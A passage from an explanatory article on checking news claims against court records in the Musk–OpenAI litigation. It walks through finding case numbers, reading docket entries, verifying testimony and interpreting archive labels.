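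All this justifies early reporting and the privilege that protects it, but not leaving out what kind of document a claim comes from. "In an unsworn complaint" is four words, and Goldman explained on the day of the filing that the judge hadn't yet accepted the brief. It is harder to insist that a newsroom update thousands of old articles. But corrections are a poor substitute for getting the first report right, because people still rely to some extent on a mistaken news report after seeing it corrected, according to research described in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016).

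### Tracing a news claim to the docket

A docket is a court's numbered list of everything filed in a case. With a case number, a reader can often find the original document behind a news story in a few minutes.

1. Work out who is making the claim and in what document. If the article says only "court documents", look for a link, or see how another outlet described the same filing that day.
2. Find the case number. Musk's case is 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, where 4 stands for the court's Oakland division, 24 for the year, "cv" for civil and YGR for the judge's initials. Federal courts stamp the number across the top of each page, which helps when a copy turns up on an unrelated website.
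3. Open the docket. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and CourtListener offers many of the same documents free. California's suit is in a state court, so its filings are on the San Francisco Superior Court's site instead.
4. Read the title on the first page. Encode's filing calls itself a "motion for leave to file" an amicus brief, so it is a request for permission. A note under the title adds that the proposed brief came with it.
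5. Search the later entries for the document's number. The former employees' requests are numbers 152 and 154. Gonzalez Rogers listed both at the top of her May 2025 order and again at the end, so a search for "152" leads to the refusal even if no newspaper mentioned it.
6. Read the pages around the quoted passage, and check whether the speaker saw the event or heard about it from someone else.

Spoken testimony takes more work to check. Court reporters sell trial transcripts, and federal courts generally keep them off PACER for the first 90 days. Lawyers may also have filed the parts of a deposition that they played to the jury. Until a transcript is available, the best check is to compare reports by two journalists who were in the courtroom and didn't copy each other.

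Archives can shorten the search, but their labels are incomplete. A Law360 page on Musk's case lists an "Opinion", "Musk's motion for preliminary injunction", "Jennings' amicus brief" (from Delaware's attorney general) and an "Amended complaint", so a reader can tell a ruling from an accusation before opening either. But the label "ENCODE's brief" doesn't show that Encode is an outsider to the case, and "Microsoft's opposition to ENCODE" doesn't show that the judge sided with Encode. The page also lists "OpenAI's motion to dismiss with attachments". Lawyers often attach sworn declarations and internal emails to their filings, so the strongest evidence in a case may be filed under a label that mentions only the lawyers' argument.
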